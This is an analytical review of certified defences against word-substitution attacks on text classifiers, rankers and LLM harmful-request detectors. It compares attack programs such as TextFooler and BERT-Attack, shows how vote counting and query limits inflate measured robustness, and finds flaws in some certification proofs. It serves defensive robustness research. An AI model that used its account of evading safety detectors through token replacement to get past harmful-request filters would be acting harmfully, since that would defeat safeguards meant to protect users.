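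Additional copies may add few certificates. With two labels and a 1% error rate, going from 5,000 to 100,000 copies reduces the sampling correction from 0.046 to 0.010, so the extra 95,000 runs help only texts whose estimated margin falls between those two values.

The CISS paper provides a more direct test, because its tuning experiments cut the main sample from 30,000 copies to 300 and raised the allowed error rate from 0.1% to 5%. Certified accuracy was 75.25% on IMDB and 90.47% on Yelp, compared with 76.45% and 90.58% in the full runs. Using a hundred times as many copies therefore allowed a much lower error rate but certified hardly any more texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues quote the figures from the smaller runs as CISS's results, which makes their own lead look slightly larger than it is.

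Generating the copies can also take a lot of computation if a language model chooses the replacement words. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for large language models, avoids these extra model queries by taking synonyms from WordNet and word vectors. It also removes less informative words from the text.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on staircase rewordings with lists of 250 reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 86.17% to 81.07%. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 91.52% to 88.68%, and did not fall with lists of 50.

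### Is WordDP really thirty times faster?

Wang and colleagues, who introduced WordDP, measured the average time to certify one text and return its label, using an LSTM:

| Method | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| WordDP | 6.25 s | 3.21 s |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 230.35 s | 96.68 s |
| Ratio | 37 | 30 |

They attribute the difference to the time it takes to compute which words two synonym sets share. But a defender can compute and store these overlaps in advance, so each new text requires only one lookup per word and a multiplication.

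The calculation is small even without stored overlaps. If each of the 270 words in an average IMDB review has eight synonyms and each perturbation set has 100 words, finding all the overlaps takes 270 × 8 × 100 = 216,000 checks of whether a word is in a set. An ordinary computer can do this in well under a second. A vocabulary of 50,000 words takes 40 million checks, which is still a small job, and a defender has to do it only once.

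Set comparisons could account for most of the 224-second difference on IMDB if the program repeated them for every copy, which would mean about a billion checks for 5,000 copies. The repetition would be unnecessary because q_X is the same for all copies of a text.

The gap could also come from the number of copies each method drew for the timings, which Wang and colleagues don't state. If Ye and colleagues' method drew its standard 5,000 and both methods took equally long per copy, the reported times would imply that WordDP drew only about 136 copies on IMDB and 166 on AG News. If the overlaps are stored and both methods draw the same number of copies, they should take almost the same time, since WordDP runs the classifier only once more.

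## How do these classifiers fare against real attacks and unlisted words?

A certificate covers only the swaps on the defender's list, but attackers can use words that aren't on it. Zeng and colleagues, whose method hides random words instead of swapping them, raised this objection to all earlier certified methods for text, including Ye and colleagues'. The attack program TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates for each word. BERT-Attack has no fixed list, because it uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. Other attacks misspell words, turning "football" into "fo0tba1l", which no thesaurus contains.

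Even synonym lists made from similar sources can differ a good deal. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences against word swaps, used an attacker's list made from counter-fitted vectors and a defender's list made from plain GloVe. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. A certificate depends instead on the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender has listed, which the paper doesn't give.

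The objection is weaker when the extra candidates aren't really synonyms, which was true of most near neighbours in Chiang and Lee's comparison. Swapping in such words often changes the meaning, and then a changed label may be correct. But a misspelling usually leaves the meaning clear to a human reader, so a defender can't dismiss it in the same way.

### What would it cost to cover more words?

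Adding more words to the synonym lists covers more attacks, but it can also make a review impossible to certify. Suppose an attacker can change ten words in a review, each with a perturbation set of 100 words, and the least similar listed synonym shares 95 of them. The product of the overlaps is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so q_X is 0.401. With 5,000 copies and two labels, the limit on q_X is 0.477, so a unanimous vote certifies the review. If the defender then adds a more distant synonym to each list, one that shares only 80 of the 100 words, the product drops to 0.107 and q_X rises to 0.893, so the review can't be certified. Even three such words would be too many, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and the product has to stay above 0.523.

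The defender could use larger perturbation sets to raise the overlaps again, but very large sets garble the copies, as they did in Ye and colleagues' experiment with 1,000-word sets. Longer synonym lists also link more words into chains.

Ye and colleagues suggest adding an unknown-word token to every perturbation set, so that any two words share at least one replacement. On its own, this achieves very little. If each set holds 100 words and the token, a word and its unlisted replacement may share only the token, an overlap of 1/101. A single swap could then replace 99% of the copies.

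The token helps only if the defender draws it far more often than any word. If it comes up with probability w at every position, any two words overlap by at least w, and r unlisted words leave at least a share wʳ of the copies intact. For a unanimous vote over 5,000 copies with two labels, this is how large w has to be:

| Unlisted words the attacker may use | Share of positions that must show the token |
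|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% |
| 2 | 72.3% |
| 3 | 80.6% |
| 5 | 87.8% |
| 10 | 93.7% |

With five unlisted words, only about one word in eight remains visible, so the method is more or less masking. When Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words in AG News items, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still labelled 91.1% of the items correctly, and they could certify more than half of the items against any change to five words. On SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, the same masking rate reduced accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing, because it usually hides the few words that express an opinion. In Chiang and Lee's data, TextFooler changed about nine words in an average news item, which is more than the five covered by Zeng and colleagues' certificates.

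### Accuracy under attack

If the attacker uses unlisted words, one can still run attack programs and count how many texts keep the right label. Li and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and three other groups did this for random swaps. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) introduced ADFAR, which rewords only the texts that look attacked. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the network. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) introduced ATINTER, a second language model that rewrites each text before the classifier reads it. All five groups were proposing their own defence, so they had less reason to make random swaps work as well as possible.

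The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. MR is another collection of sentences from film reviews, and the task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Study | Dataset | Copies per answer | No defence | Random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AG News | 100, scores averaged | 19.1 | 31.8 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | 16, scores averaged | 10.3 | 39.5 |
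| Zeng and colleagues | AG News | 100, scores averaged | 5.6 | 26.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | AG News | 100, votes counted | 5.6 | 78.6 |
| Bao and colleagues | MR | not stated | 16.9 | 55.4 |
| Bao and colleagues | SST-2 | not stated | 39.8 | 75.6 |
| Bao and colleagues | IMDB | not stated | 12.4 | 88.1 |
| Bao and colleagues | MNLI | not stated | 11.3 | 54.7 |
| Hoang and colleagues | AG News | not stated | 36.8 | 46.7 |
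| Hoang and colleagues | IMDB | not stated | 11.9 | 50.5 |
| Gupta and colleagues | MR | 30 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SST-2 | 30 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | AG News | 30 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | MNLI | 30 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Gupta and colleagues leave out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so their figures would be slightly lower still on the measure that the others use. They drew 30 copies because they found 100 impractical. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Hoang and colleagues give the number of copies, but random swaps took 1.8 times as long as plain BERT in Bao and colleagues' test and 24 times as long in Hoang and colleagues'. A graphics processor can run several copies at once, so these ratios don't reveal the exact number, but both groups probably used far fewer than the 5,000 behind Ye and colleagues' certificates.

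Results are similarly mixed for other attack programs and models. Under BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.3% on AG News with 100 copies, up from 27.2% without a defence, and 38.5% on IMDB with 16 copies, up from 5.8%. Hoang and colleagues found that random swaps raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 11.4% to 63.6%. Against a program that paraphrases whole phrases, they found that random swaps raised BERT's accuracy on AG News from 4.8% to only 17.0%.

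Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, while accuracy under TextFooler's attack was only 39.5% in Li and colleagues' test. These results are compatible because certified accuracy has to stay at or below accuracy under attack only when both are measured on the same classifier and the attacker keeps to the defender's list. Li and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a different list, and they averaged the scores from 16 copies instead of counting votes over thousands.

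### Why the studies disagree

Much of the variation comes from how the attacks were set up. On AG News, the accuracy of undefended BERT under TextFooler ranges from 5.6% to 36.8% across four studies, so TextFooler must have had much more freedom in some of them. Li and colleagues let it change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review. They also required the altered text to stay close to the original, as judged by a sentence-comparison model, and capped queries at 50 times the length of the text, while Gupta and colleagues set no limit on queries.

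Hoang and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' rules, and the two sets of results agree fairly well when measured by gains over undefended BERT. Random swaps added 12.7 points on AG News in one study and 9.9 in the other. On IMDB, they added 29.2 and 38.6 points, respectively.

Accuracy also depends on whether the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. When Li and colleagues gave the defender this list, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. This gain of about 15 points was larger than the gain from random swaps over undefended BERT without the list. Two other defences that rely on synonym lists, including DNE, improved by 11 and 16 points when they used the attacker's list. These results support Zeng and colleagues' objection, though random swaps gave some protection even with the wrong list.

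The widest disagreement is between Bao and colleagues, who measured 55.4% on MR, and Gupta and colleagues, who measured 3.7%, which is lower than with no defence. Training could explain part of the gap, because Gupta and colleagues describe random swaps as a method that doesn't retrain the classifier, whereas Ye and colleagues trained theirs on reworded text. Random swaps also lowered accuracy on unaltered AG News items from 94.9% to 91.2% in Gupta and colleagues' test, but by only 0.2 points in Li and colleagues' benchmark. One would expect the larger drop from a classifier that had never seen reworded text.

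Chance errors could explain some of the rest. Gupta and colleagues note that the published program gives different results in different runs, so it draws new copies each time. If 65% of all possible copies of a text get the correct label, a vote over 30 copies is wrong about 3% of the time, so an attack program that submits 100 such texts will almost certainly get at least one wrong label by chance. If the attack stops there and is counted as a success, the score understates the defence. Running the final text several more times would expose such false successes. Hoang and colleagues did this in one of their tests of AdvFooler, giving each supposedly successful text to the model five times and taking the most common label.

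### How votes can mislead an attack program

Randomness and voting can also make a defence look better than it is. TextFooler and similar programs use small changes in the classifier's scores to choose their swaps. Suppose that over 100 copies of a film review, the average score for "positive" is 0.98. Deleting "plot" lowers it to 0.97, and deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.90. A program given these averages can try replacing "superb" first. But if every copy still scores above one half, the vote is 100 to 0 in all three cases, and a program given only the vote counts has no basis for choosing a word. The attack can then fail even though two well-chosen swaps might be enough to change the label.

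Zeng and colleagues found that votes on AG News were this lopsided. They measured the entropy of the vote shares, which is zero for a unanimous vote and grows as the vote becomes more divided. At the start of TextFooler's attack, the average entropy for random swaps was 0.006. With 100 copies, the average would be about that if nine texts in ten had a unanimous vote and the tenth had a single stray vote.

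Zeng and colleagues' classifier kept 78.6% accuracy when TextFooler attacked it using vote counts, but only 26.1% when TextFooler used averaged scores. Li and colleagues report the same 78.6%, probably from the same experiment, since the two papers share three authors. Both groups recommend averaged scores for comparing defences.

Misspellings aren't in any synonym list, so they help test whether the defence relies on its lists. Under DeepWordBug, a program that makes typing errors, random swaps with counted votes scored 78.4%, almost the same as under TextFooler, even though the defender had TextFooler's list. Averaging scores instead of counting votes gave 31.9% under DeepWordBug. If the protection came mostly from the lists, the defence should have scored much higher against synonyms than against typing errors.

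Results for Zeng and colleagues' own method show even more clearly that a high score under attack with counted votes doesn't imply a strong guarantee. The version that hides 5% of the words can certify almost nothing, yet it scored 68.6% under TextFooler with counted votes. The version that hides 90% can certify many texts against changes to five words, but it scored only 51.9%. With averaged scores, the order reverses, with the 5% version at 13.2% and the 90% version at 47.3%.

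Drawing fresh random copies for each query adds a second obstacle, because the same text gets a slightly different result each time. If the classifier assigns the correct label to 80% of all possible copies, that label's share in a sample of 16 has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of most single swaps. The standard deviation falls to 4 points with 100 copies and 0.6 with 5,000, so using more copies makes certification easier but removes most of this accidental protection. Fixing the random seed helps against repeated submissions, but it also removes the variation between identical queries.

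Hoang and colleagues tested random substitution without voting by giving an ordinarily trained BERT one randomly reworded copy of the text per query. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 9.2% to 21.4% under TextBugger, which alters both words and characters, and from 8.9% to 18.5% under BERT-Attack. Since there was no vote, the gain must have another cause. The random answers may disrupt the attacker's search, or a random swap could sometimes replace the very word the attacker had planted. On AG News there was hardly any benefit, and accuracy under BERT-Attack fell by 2.7 points.

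### Attackers who allow for the randomness

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of counted votes with averaged scores is close to an adaptive attack on random swaps, because it changes only the output available to the attack program. The loss of more than 50 points suggests that most of the apparent robustness came from coarse feedback.

Hoang and colleagues ran a more explicit adaptive test on AdvFooler, their own defence. They modified two attack programs to allow for the noise, which takes extra queries. With the usual limit on queries, the modified programs did worse than the originals. AdvFooler's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 50.1% to 70.2% because the modified program ran out of queries. With ten times as many queries, accuracy fell to 41.0%, compared with 36.8% for undefended BERT. AdvFooler had lost about two thirds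 of its original gain over BERT, and the result for TextBugger was much the same. AdvFooler doesn't vote over copies, so one can't apply these numbers to random swaps, but they show how much a limit on queries can inflate a random defence's measured accuracy.

A company that runs a classifier can withhold its scores and limit queries, and Zeng and colleagues expect voting to help considerably in real use. But withholding scores doesn't hinder newer attack programs, such as LBA and SEP-Attack, which don't need them.

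### Texts that had already fooled another model

One can also avoid the search problem by taking texts that have fooled an undefended model and giving them to the defended one. In the Text-CRS paper, Zhang and colleagues did this with 500 successful texts per attack for each dataset and network, and drew 20,000 copies of each text. The undefended models score zero on these texts by construction. Here are the averages in percent, over AG News, Amazon and IMDB with an LSTM and BERT (only BERT for the inserted words that BERT itself suggests):

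| Change to the text | What the figure counts for random swaps | Random swaps | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | certified texts | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| Reordered words | correct labels, no guarantee | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Inserted synonyms | correct labels, no guarantee | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Inserted words suggested by BERT | correct labels, no guarantee | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Deleted words | correct labels, no guarantee | 66.8 | 77.1 |

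The figure for synonym swaps is close to the same paper's certified accuracy on unaltered texts, which averaged 85.9% for random swaps with lists of 50 words. The doubts about what Zhang and colleagues counted as a certificate apply here too. So the smoothed classifier found texts that the undefended models had mislabeled hardly harder than ordinary ones. They may have been easier in one respect, because an attack program normally starts only from texts that its target labels correctly.

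An attack on the smoothed classifier would probably have found more damaging texts. The test also lacks a control. A second undefended BERT, trained separately, would probably label some of these texts correctly too, because an attack program targets the weaknesses of one particular model. Without the second BERT's accuracy on these texts, one can't tell how much of the 86.5% comes from random swaps.

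Ye and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover reordering, insertion or deletion, because it assumes that every word stays in its place. The smoothed classifier still labelled most of these texts correctly, but results varied widely between datasets. With BERT, it was right on 86.8% of reordered news items but only 55.8% of news items with deleted words. Some of these errors may have occurred because the edits changed the texts' meaning. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether the altered texts still meant the same as the originals. Depending on the dataset, only 53% to 63% of the reordered texts passed, compared with 73% to 78% of the texts with deleted words.

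## Can the method protect search rankings and large language models?

Search engines return an ordered list rather than a single label, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, certify the top of the list. A list is certified for its top K if no permitted synonym swaps can lift a lower-ranked document into the top K. This matters in practice because website owners already edit their pages to climb in the results.

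### Keeping documents out of the top results

CertDR, a system by Wu and colleagues, starts from a model that scores each document's relevance to a query between 0 and 1. It makes many reworded copies of each document, scores them all and ranks each document by the average score of its copies. The query stays unchanged.

Ye and colleagues' proof works for averages of such scores as well as for vote shares, so rewording a document X can raise its average score by at most q_X. CertDR issues a certificate if

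s_K − s_(K+1) − (the largest q_X among the documents below rank K) > 0

where s_K is the average score of the document at rank K. For labels the deduction was 2q_X, but here a single q_X is enough, since the attacked document's score rises while the score at rank K stays put. The guarantee holds even if the authors of all the lower-ranked documents reword them at the same time.

The test is stricter than necessary. Suppose the document at rank K scores 0.80, the next one scores 0.60 with a q_X of 0.1, and one near the bottom scores 0.05 with a q_X of 0.5. The test fails because 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.5 is negative. But rewording can raise the next document to at most 0.70 and the one near the bottom to at most 0.55, so neither can reach the top K. Checking each document separately would take no extra runs of the model, since the engine has already scored them all to produce the ranking.

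CertDR also doesn't account for pages that spammers reworded into the top K before the engine computed the certificate. The certificate then protects those pages from competitors. To rule this out, an engine could also subtract the largest q_X within the top K, because undoing the swaps can't lower a document's score by more than that. With both deductions, the same documents would have made the top K without any rewording.

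Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, with 100 candidate texts per query. Some queries had whole documents to rank, averaging 1,129 words, and others had passages averaging 58 words. With BERT as the base model, these are the percentages of queries that got a certificate:

| K | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
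| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

These shares are far below those for film reviews, largely because a ranking has to fit 100 scores between 0 and 1. With 1,000 copies and 95% confidence, Wu and colleagues allow 0.086 for sampling error, so a certificate requires a gap of more than 0.086 between two neighbouring scores. All the gaps together can't exceed 1. A query can therefore get certificates for at most 11 of the 99 possible values of K, even if synonyms have no effect at all. (The allowance should really be about 0.12. The figure of 0.086 covers errors in two scores, but the engine picks those two from 100 estimates.)

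Each certificate depends on one gap, between the passages ranked K and K + 1. The fifth passage may be well ahead of the sixth but close behind the fourth, which explains why more passage lists have a certificate for K = 5 than for K = 4.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the rankings with PRADA, their own attack program. It raised the rank of 96.7% of the attacked documents when there was no defence, 57.0% when the ranker had trained on extra reworded documents, and 40.0% under CertDR. But the CertDR figure covers only the six queries (3% of 200) with a certificate for K = 10, while the other two cover all 200. Wu and colleagues also count any rise in rank as a success, although a certificate doesn't prevent a document from climbing from rank 60 to rank 50. It would be more useful to report how many attacked documents entered a certified top K, which should be none if the attack used only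 the listed synonyms.

The clearest result is that smoothing harms rankings less when the model has trained on reworded text. Wu and colleagues measured ranking quality by the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant document is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Counting only the first ten results, BERT scored 0.443 on the original documents. The smoothed ranker scored 0.226 when BERT had trained only on original text and 0.364 when it had trained on reworded text, which recovered a little under two thirds of the loss. Smoothing may therefore work poorly for people who use a large language model that they can't retrain.

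### Filling hidden words with synonyms

*CluCERT* applies smoothing to language models that a defender can reach only by sending them prompts. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts the words of the text by importance, and the least important ones are dropped, which leaves n words.
2. For each copy, the defender picks s of the n positions at random and keeps those words. A synonym replaces each of the other words.
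3. BERT turns each copy into a vector, and a clustering program groups copies with similar vectors. The defender keeps only the largest group.
4. A large language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

According to the paper's main theorem, replacing d words can change a label's vote share by at most

γ · (1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s))

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of n. The fraction is the probability that none of the d replaced words is among those kept. For a text of ten words of which the defender keeps four, and one replaced word, it is 126/210 = 0.6, so the expression in brackets is 0.4. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, stands for how often the model's answer changes when a copy does keep a replaced word. As in Ye and colleagues' test, the winner's lead must exceed twice the bound.

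The formula comes from masking, where it is correct. A mask looks the same whatever word it hides, so the original and the attacked text produce the same copy whenever all the words the attacker replaced are masked. Synonyms depend on the words they replace, but *CluCERT* claims in its appendix that the same result holds for them, on the grounds that the positions alone determine how the gaps are filled.

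In the paper's own example of a damaging swap, a language model labelled a sentence about an airline's "thoughtful" response positive, but labelled it mixed when "polite" replaced "thoughtful". Suppose the defender's only substitute for "thoughtful" is "considerate" and the only one for "polite" is "courteous", and the model treats each substitute like the word it replaces. If the defender keeps four words out of ten, the model labels every copy of the original positive, so the lead is 1. The test requires a lead of more than 2 × 0.4 × γ, which is at most 0.8, so it certifies that no single replacement can change the label. But after "polite" replaces "thoughtful", the model labels every copy mixed.

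Calculating the overlap as Ye and colleagues do would reveal this mistake. The two words have no substitutes in common, so their overlap is 0 and no certificate is possible. *CluCERT* defines its radius by the number of replaced words and does not limit which new words can be used, so an attacker can nearly always find a word with an overlap of 0.

The choice of γ causes a separate problem. The appendix defines γ as the largest probability, over all pairs of texts, that the model's answers differ. If the fill and the model's answers are fixed, this probability is either 0 or 1 for each pair, so γ is 1 if any single replacement changes an answer. In practice, the paper sets γ to roughly the winning label's vote share, which assumes that the copies affected by an attack vote like all the others. An attacker would choose words for which this assumption is false. Suppose the defender keeps 30%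 of the words, and 75% of the copies of a review are labelled positive, including every copy that keeps "superb". Replacing "superb" can change the label of all the copies that keep it, which reduces the positive share to 45%. The formula subtracts only 0.75 × 0.3, which leaves 52.5%, so the review still gets a certificate.

The filter has no proof either. The algorithm in *CluCERT* inserts the filtered vote shares into a bound derived for unfiltered ones. A second theorem shows that the computed radius grows if filtering widens the lead, but not that the radius is valid. Suppose 510 of 1,000 copies form a cluster labelled positive and the other 490 form a cluster labelled negative. The filter discards the smaller cluster, which raises the lead from 0.02 to 1. If an attack moves 11 copies from the positive cluster to the negative one, the filtered vote becomes unanimous for "negative".

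Finally, the radius applies to the text that remains after the unimportant words are dropped, but an attacker changes the text before that step. Replacing one word could cause the language model to keep different words, so the remaining text could differ by several words.

These are the average radii, measured in replaced words, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and 1,000 copies per text. All four methods use the shortened texts. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

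| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, as in Zeng and colleagues' method | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without the filter | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The last two rows aren't valid guarantees, for the reasons above. For GSM8K, a radius of 1 that covered every word would also be undesirable, because replacing "three" with "four" in a problem changes the correct answer.

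The tests with attack programs don't depend on the proof. With the open model Vicuna, TextBugger succeeded against 29.8% of AG News texts under CluCERT and 47.1% under masking. On SST-2, it succeeded against 41.3% and 52.3%. So filling the gaps with synonyms probably makes attacks harder, at least for attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

A defender could repair the main argument by filling each gap using only the words that remain visible. SelfDenoise similarly has a language model fill in the masked words. The filled copy then doesn't depend on the hidden word, and the masking formula applies with γ = 1. To keep a filter, the defender could judge each copy without comparing it with the received text or the other copies, and count rejected copies as votes for an extra label. The filter would then be part of the base classifier.

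### Replacing words without a synonym list

Chen and colleagues' harmful-request detectors need no synonym list, because both the attacker and the defender may replace a token with any other. In each copy of the request, each token stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise becomes a random token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The smoothed detector's score is the share of copies that the base detector flags as harmful, and the smoothed detector flags the request if this share reaches a threshold.

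Dropping the synonym list removes nearly all of the overlap the proof depends on. The original and attacked requests almost never produce the same copy unless the noise overwrites every token the attacker changed. The probability of that is about 0.1 for one token and about 0.1^d for d tokens. With synonym lists, the overlap can be 0.95 or more.

The bound is simplest if the noise consists of masks. If a share p of the copies is flagged before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

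p − (1 − 0.1^d)

This is the same deduction Ye and colleagues make, with an overlap of 0.1 for every replaced token. Random tokens do slightly better in theory because, unlike masks, they don't show which positions the noise has changed. But the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two kinds of noise gave the same radius in 11 of 12 cases.

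No majority vote can survive such small overlaps, since a single replaced token may affect 90% of the copies. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.000046, so that about one flagged copy in 22,000 is enough. This is possible because they certify only that harmful requests stay flagged, and not that harmless ones stay unflagged. The table shows what share of the copies must be flagged before the attack, using the formula for masks:

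| Replaced tokens | Copies in common, synonyms with overlap 0.95 | Copies in common, any token | Share that must be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 10% | 90.005% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 1% | 99.005% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 0.1% | 99.905% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 0.01% | 99.995% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.001% | impossible |

The GPT-4o detector had an average radius of 2.02 tokens, out of a maximum of four. This average covers 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with a million copies of each. Detectors built on smaller models reached between 1.02 and 1.86.

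More noise would increase the overlap, but it would also replace the words that make a request recognisably harmful. The average radius for a detector built on Llama-3-8B fell from 1.54 at a replacement probability of 0.1 to 1.06 at 0.25 and 0.66 at 0.5. A less extreme threshold doesn't work either. In six combinations of model and noise, the average radius was about 1.6 at the chosen threshold and zero at a threshold of 0.1.

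The useful radius is also limited by how many words can change before a text means something else. A synonym list excludes most replacements that change the meaning, so a certificate can reasonably cover every word. Without a list, an attacker can change "hack into" to "log into", and a detector that still flags the request is wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated that an average of 2.12 tokens per request could change before the harmful meaning might be lost. A much larger radius would suggest that the detector no longer responded to meaning. The average radius exceeded the estimate in one experiment, reaching 2.76, when GPT-4o restored masked words before the detector classified the text. GPT-4o sometimes reconstructed a harmful request from the context after the incriminating words had been removed.

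The low threshold can also inconvenience ordinary users, because a harmless request is blocked if even one in 22,000 of its garbled copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues tested harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and none of the 100,000 copies of each prompt was flagged. They point out that they used these same prompts to choose the threshold, so the result doesn't establish the false-alarm rate on other harmless requests.

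### Prompting a model instead of training it

Smoothing works with any base classifier, including a prompted language model. The model can give different answers to the same altered copy of a text, as long as each answer depends only on that copy and on chance. But the certificate holds only for that model and prompt. If the provider updates the model, the defender has to measure the vote shares again.

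The harder problem is getting large majorities from a model that has never trained on the noisy copies. Synonym swaps may be mild enough for a model to cope without this training. In *CluCERT*'s tests, Vicuna labelled 91.0% of unattacked SST-2 sentences correctly without fine-tuning, although the paper doesn't report its accuracy without smoothing. Random tokens do far more damage, and Chen and colleagues found that smaller models handle such text poorly. They therefore use another model, the purifier, to try to restore each copy before it reaches the detector. The purifier counts as part of the base classifier, so the proof still holds.

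Their main purifier is a language model trained to reverse this kind of noise. They also tried prompting general models to do the job, with a detector built on Llama-3-8B. These are the average radii:

| Purifier | Masks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to remove noise | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2.76 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3, prompted | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna, prompted | 0.00 | 0.00 |

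Vicuna often repeated its instructions instead of restoring the text, and Llama-3 sometimes returned "(no output)". GPT-4o restored masked text well but did worse with random tokens, where it had to guess which words were wrong and often replaced harmful words with harmless ones. Masks are therefore the better choice for a prompted model, since using random tokens instead barely strengthens the proof.

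The wording of the prompt also affects the radius. Chen and colleagues instruct the detector to call a request safe if its content is unclear, which prevents false alarms on garbled harmless text. But it also makes the detector more likely to pass a garbled harmful request. The table above shows that if even 1% of the votes are wrong in this way, a radius of 2 is ruled out.

### What thousands of calls per answer would cost

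A large language model needs much more computation than BERT to process each copy of a text. With 1,000 copies per text, as in the CluCERT experiments, a service that handles a million messages a day would need a billion model calls a day. For search, CertDR scores 1,000 copies of each of 100 documents, which takes 100,000 model runs per query. A search engine can't compute these scores in advance for new queries, because each score depends on both the query and the document.

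Chen and colleagues drew a million copies per request, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors. They calculated that 100,000 copies would have given the same average radius, and that 10,000 would have lowered it from 1.63 to 1.37 for random tokens.

Running the detector would still take a lot of computation, because the method guarantees only that a tiny share of the copies will be flagged after the attack. If that share is exactly at the threshold, a system needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of flagging at least one. With 1,000 copies, the chance is under 5%. A chatbot would have to run the purifier and the detector 100,000 times each before answering one message, to protect against about two replaced tokens.
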